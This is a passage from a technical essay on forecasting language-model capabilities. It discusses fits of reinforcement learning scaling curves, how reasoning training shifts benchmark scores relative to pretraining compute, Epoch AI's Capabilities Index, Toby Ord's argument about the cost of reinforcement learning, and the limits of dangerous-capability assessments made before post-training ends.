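Near its midpoint, a sigmoid is close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Between 25% and 75% of the total gain, the two differ by at most 2.5% of that gain. This stretch covers less than a fourfold increase in compute in ScaleRL's longest run. With a B of 0.5, it would cover an 81-fold increase, and a developer could easily mistake it for a permanent trend. Far below the midpoint, the share of the gain achieved is roughly (C/C_mid)^B, which bends upwards on a logarithmic compute axis.

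A sigmoid with a known start still has three unknown constants, which are its asymptote, its midpoint and B. A straight line has only two, its slope and height, so many sigmoids with different asymptotes look like the same line. In the table's invented example, every run starts at 20%. The sigmoid with an asymptote of 60% has a midpoint of 1,000 hours and a B of 1, and the one with an asymptote of 80% has a midpoint of 2,282 hours and a B of 0.84.

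| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 550 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2,000 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 46.2 |
| 10,000 | 56.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 |

Up to 1,000 hours, the three curves differ by less than a point. An AIME score averaged over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems has a sampling error of up to 1.6 points, so it could not distinguish the curves. At 2,000 hours they are still only about two points apart, so a forecast one doubling ahead can be accurate while the ceiling is still unknown.

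Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line to each run's first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. The fits predicted later scores well for mathematics and for the average over benchmarks, but less reliably for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

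Within the first 200 steps, the two formulas, a straight line and a sigmoid, were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. The early fits did not clearly show which formula would match each run better.

The fitted asymptotes are another reason for caution. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid's asymptote was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and its midpoint was at about 20,000 steps, 100 times the length of the fitted stretch. For the mixed run on the same benchmark, the asymptote was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when they measured it in steps. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated on logarithmic scales, so a well-determined asymptote would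 have been nearly the same with either. On AIME 2024, the mixed run's two asymptotes were close, at 46.6% and 45.8%, but the model was already scoring 46.2% by step 200.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why the formulas fit. In their simplified model, training makes valid strategies for solving a problem more likely, and they prove that both a sigmoid and a straight line approximate the resulting scores over a limited range. The approximation improves as the range narrows, so it does not justify extrapolating far. They note that the fitted A need not equal the score the model would eventually approach.

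### The curves that developers publish

When Meta introduced its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it reported that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. Scores on held-out tests also rose. Sixteen attempts per problem are too few to establish whether the rise in pass@16 reflects new abilities.

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 improved log-linearly over many thousands of steps. Its charts show scores on AIME 2025 and a hard set of recent LiveCodeBench problems for a run focused on science and mathematics, and on SWE-bench Verified for a run focused on coding agents. The AIME and LiveCodeBench curves are smoothed by averaging three neighbouring checkpoints. The finished model already scores close to 100% on AIME 2025, so any log-linear trend on that benchmark must now end.

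These charts are good evidence that reinforcement learning can keep improving a large model for a long time. They are less useful for forecasting, partly because both companies report training length in steps. The compute each step takes depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 1.75 times as many steps took nearly twice the compute, because the answers grew longer.

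Even two runs with the same total compute can use it very differently. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided compute into what was used for writing attempts, updating the model and judging the attempts. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with several kinds of reward. For a 3B model with simple rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest training reward often used about 72% of their compute on updates. When a 7B reward model judged the reasoning, the figure was about 44%. These were small runs that trained only a few added weights, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

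Each published curve also follows a single base model, so it cannot show how a base with lower pretraining loss would change the curve's level or slope. For pretraining decisions, Microsoft AI trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size and fits a scaling law to their losses. Applying reinforcement learning to several of these models would let researchers compare curves across base losses.

### What the fits take as given

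Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. It also assumes a fixed verifier, the program that checks the answers. If some reference answers are wrong, or the verifier rejects correct answers written in an unusual form, the asymptote will be lower for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

The problem set matters just as much. An asymptote of 0.645 applies to problems from the same collection as the training problems, and progress on those may not carry over to others. In the ScaleRL runs with smaller batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out Polaris problems was still rising. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics and code, each subject had its own curve, with a steepness of 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

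Some measures of performance may not follow a predictable curve. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained networks from scratch to play two video games. They could extrapolate an Elo rating across a hundredfold increase in compute, but not the average game score. The Elo rating depends on how often one network outscores another on the same levels. In one of the games, the best model size for a given compute budget did not always grow with the budget. They argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

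Predictions from a fitted curve also hold only if training remains stable. Khatri and colleagues' GRPO run broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers was cut off at the length limit. In runs with a batch of 768, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off. Such a failure can't be predicted from the sigmoid, so Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of unfinished answers separately.

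The main limitation is that developers can estimate the constants only from a run that has already begun. Khatri and colleagues describe finding laws that include pretraining compute and model size as a natural next step. Until someone finds such laws for language models, a developer can use these curves to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict what reinforcement learning will do for a base model that does not yet exist.

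## Forecasting frontier models when pretraining is only part of training

Forecasters could once predict a model's benchmark scores before it was trained by estimating its pretraining loss from its planned compute, then its scores from that loss. Post-training has made the second step unreliable. In OpenAI's releases between late 2024 and August 2025, a model with more pretraining repeatedly scored below models with more reasoning training, so a forecast based on pretraining loss could have been far off.

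### From compute to loss to score

The first step uses a scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to the losses of smaller models. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + K/C^α

where C is the pretraining compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and K and α are constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L∞ is 1.7 and that a model using 10²⁴ operations has a loss of 2.2, which leaves 0.5 nats to remove. If α is 0.15, ten times the compute multiplies that 0.5 by 10^−0.15, or 0.71, and the loss falls to 2.05.

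In the second step, forecasters read a score off a curve like the ones Du and colleagues found for their base models. Since loss falls smoothly with compute, they often plot scores against compute instead of loss.

Post-training doesn't affect the first step, because pretraining is over by then. But models with the same pretraining loss can get different scores after post-training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, for example, have the same base model but differ by 39 points on AIME 2024. A score now depends on the base model, the post-training and the inference compute, which is the computation used to produce answers. A forecasting curve fitted to models with light post-training and short answers can predict scores only for other models of that kind.

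### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes two ways of improving models: more pretraining, and training them to reason before they answer. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was an example of the first. It had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it did not reason at length before answering.

GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected from its pretraining scale. In The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says the model matched what the company would expect from the next tenfold increase in scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. The evidence is thin, since Chen was describing his own company's product and tmychow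 extrapolated from another developer's models, but neither account suggests that pretraining had stopped working.

The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and two reasoning models. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's earlier announcement, where GPT-4o scored three points lower on GPQA than it does here, so small differences mean little.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
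| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | – | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3 | 32.6 | – | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (examinations in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | – | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table and scored four times as high on AIME. Yet an exact forecast of its AIME score would still have been 50 points below the score of o3-mini, which OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. GPT-4.5 was stronger on factual questions, correctly answering 62.5% of the short questions in SimpleQA, while three other OpenAI models scored between 15% and 47%. On the two programming benchmarks, o3-mini was 23 points ahead on one and 22 behind on the other, so even knowing a test's subject is not enough to predict which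 kind of training will matter more.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had usually increased compute about a hundredfold from one numbered generation to the next. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining compute to continue that pattern.

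Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop in compute with a rough illustration. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then improve on GPT-4.5 by spending more on post-training.

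This does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and more experiments, and that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic in programming. This account is an outsider's inference and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

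### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare reasoning training with pretraining by calculating a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a model's pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement as reasoning training. Epoch AI first fits an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute to a family of models without reasoning training. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divides that by the pretraining compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

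Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the curve is

s(C) = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^0.65)

with C_mid at 3.16 × 10²⁵ operations. An ordinary model that used 10²⁵ operations scores 32%, and its reasoning version scores 68%. The curve reaches 68% at 10²⁶ operations, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. If reasoning training added 10% to the cost, the developer has paid 1.1 times the original price for a score that would have cost ten times as much through pretraining.

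The estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the curve. If the reasoning version had scored 90%, the estimated gain would be 93, and at 95% it would be 293. On a contest with 30 problems, one or two more correct answers could triple the estimated gain. Very large gains are also hypothetical, because there may not be enough text for the pretraining run they imply.

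Epoch AI estimates a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond from GPT-4o to o1. Estimates from two mathematics benchmarks, and from other pairs of OpenAI models, were also on the order of 10. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. The OpenAI and Anthropic comparisons both depend on a guess about which ordinary model the reasoning model came from.

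Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, and little on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. On most of the rest they gained more than five points. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. A forecaster who multiplied a model's compute by ten and read every score off the old curves would therefore overestimate how well it writes, and perhaps how well it does much of its ordinary work.

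### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average over many benchmarks is less sensitive to such differences, but a plain average breaks down when different models have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates a single ability for each model from whatever results exist. Epoch AI describes a method of this kind for a mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

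σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1 and its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The table gives the Capabilities Index for OpenAI's models, from Epoch AI's data of December 2025.

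| Model | Release | Index | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |

GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1 but scored five points lower, and their ranges do not overlap. The benefit of reasoning training therefore extended beyond one or two mathematics contests.

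The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. A trend with one such break has the form

y = a + bt + d · max(0, t − t*)

where t* is the date of the break, b the earlier rate and d the amount added to it. Here b is about 8 and d about 7. The earlier rate is the less certain of the two, because there were few record-setting models then and their scores are imprecise, as GPT-4's range of 18 points shows.

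A break in April 2024 is compatible with reasoning models having caused the change, even though OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months later. The formula requires the two lines to meet, which can put the break too early. If scores had jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then risen at the faster rate, the later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one 3/7 of a year earlier, in April.

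It does not prove that they did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 132.3 in May 2024, five points above the previous month's best model, though with wide uncertainty. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on releases over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It used these errors to choose between the curves.

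Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the evaluation organisation METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete. On these three, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

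Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and spent more compute on each answer. They also put much of their effort into reasoning models, which may partly explain why other models improved more slowly. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. The analysis is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but it can't determine how much each change contributed.

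The faster pace seems to have lasted at least until late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November, four points above GPT-5's score from a little over three months earlier. That is about 14 points a year, though the uncertainty range for Gemini's score, from 151.5 to 158.4, is too wide for a precise rate. Extending the line is a simple way to forecast the next year, but it can't predict when scores might stop rising because it doesn't account for why they rise.

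### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Progress could slow because developers run out of room to expand reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* forecast in 2025 that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs by about 2026. OpenAI had shown that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. At that pace, this compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

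The date depends on the size of the original gap, but not very strongly. A thousandfold annual increase is 3 powers of ten and a fourfold one is 0.6, so the gap closes by 2.4 powers of ten a year. Reinforcement learning would catch up in 15 months if it began at a thousandth of total compute, and in five months if it began at a tenth.

Epoch AI had to guess the starting point, mainly from DeepSeek-R1. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours for the whole process from R1-Zero to R1. At the same price of $2 an hour, that is about $294,000, or roughly 5% of the cost of the base model. Correcting an error of that size delays the predicted date by less than three months.

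At least one developer, xAI, seems to have reached the crossing point early. In July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it. The forecast was therefore about right for xAI. Outsiders cannot confirm Ord's view or properly check the forecast for the other three companies, because developers disclose too little.

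Epoch AI also said that progress might slow after the crossing. The Capabilities Index showed no clear slowdown up to December 2025, but this is weak evidence against one. Most developers may not have reached the crossing by then, and better algorithms, better training problems or longer answers could make up for slower growth in compute. Epoch AI later forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Scores alone cannot confirm this, because GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

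### Ord's argument about cost

Further gains from reinforcement learning require a much larger increase in total training compute once it uses as much compute as pretraining. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute. If the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, or by a factor of 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that gains requiring little extra total compute were therefore about to end, and that the returns are too poor to justify the larger increases.

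Ord estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from two charts OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

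The figure is approximate. A rise of 33 points over a 100-fold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A later chart for o3, in which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives a factor of about 7,400. Both estimates support his point that returns were lower than for inference, but a small error in reading the slope changes the factor a great deal.

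Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord cites estimates that this is equivalent to using about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which by his rule would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match. He thinks developers had already made an increase of about that size by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, but a second one would multiply that total by a million.

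He links the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning provides per unit of compute. This explanation is incomplete, because a constant disadvantage would move the whole curve to the right without making it flatter. The curve could flatten if answers get longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. R1-Zero's answers did get longer throughout its training, so some of the shallow slope may come from longer answers rather than from less learning at each step.

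Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) re-examines Epoch AI's estimate that roughly half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain came from training and half from extended thinking. Even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and read off the score it would have had at the older model's length. He attributed the gain up to that point to training and the rest to longer answers.

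| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The split between training and answer length is useful for estimating costs, because a developer pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. It is less useful for explaining what caused the gains, because training made the extra length productive. When DeepSeek gave GPT-4o more tokens than R1 by voting over 16 attempts, GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved. Without the training, the model might not have gained most of the 28 points on MATH at any answer length.

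Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's case, including the view that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but disputes how long the cost burden lasts. The cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five to tenfold a year, as chips improve and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones. To answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The trend may look better on benchmarks than in real use, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

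Epoch AI also considers the factor of 10,000 poorly supported. It comes from charts with few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and from a time when OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently in such a small part of the budget. In one published comparison, a newer training recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling Ord's slope would reduce the factor from 10,000 to 100. Reinforcement learning has also made some tasks possible that the earlier model could not complete with any practical amount of inference, so an exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference does not apply to those tasks.

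Ord's case is strongest as a warning against extrapolating from the gains up to 2025. Those gains depended on a part of the budget that was small enough to grow by factors of ten, and no part can keep growing that fast for long. His numbers are too uncertain to establish when or how sharply progress would slow as a result.

### What a forecaster needs to measure

Forecasting a finished model's capabilities requires knowing how it is post-trained as well as its pretraining loss. The most useful early measurements are the base model's pass@k on the target task and the learning curve from the first part of the reinforcement learning run. The forecaster also needs to know how much compute the rest of the run will use, whether the training problems resemble the target task, and whether the model is learning from a stronger teacher.

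The forecast must also state how much inference compute the model will use. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming. The model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It would have averaged 156 if its 50 submissions had been chosen at random instead of with tests and a scoring model. All three results come from the same weights, so a forecast of "the model's score" would have been too vague to check.

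Developers publish results far more readily than training inputs such as compute. OpenAI's o1 charts have no numbers on the compute axis, and its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports only a tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at inference. The Grok 4 chart likewise compares two quantities without giving a value for either. DeepSeek and Nvidia have published chip-hours, which allow a rough estimate of compute. For most leading models, forecasters outside the company must therefore infer the inputs from scores, and they cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better base model or better post-training.

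The same uncertainty affects assessments of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rated the model as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These ratings apply to the model as tested, with its particular post-training. OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to become a stronger foundation for reasoning and for agents that use tools, so the low ratings may not hold for models it builds from GPT-4.5.

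An assessment made before post-training ends can underestimate a model's capabilities. The model may know how to do a task but fail to follow the test's format, manage each step of a long task but make too many errors to finish, or not yet be able to use a larger inference budget. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME from reinforcement learning that used less than 4% as much compute as training its base model. A rule that required a new assessment only when training compute had doubled would have missed the entire gain.

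Assessors can reduce the error by fine-tuning an early checkpoint on similar tasks before they test it, as Snell and colleagues did to predict when an ability would appear. They can also allow many attempts at each task, and repeat the tests during reinforcement learning and whenever the model gets new tools or a larger inference budget. The result is still a lower bound on capability, because a better recipe may later improve the performance of the same base model.
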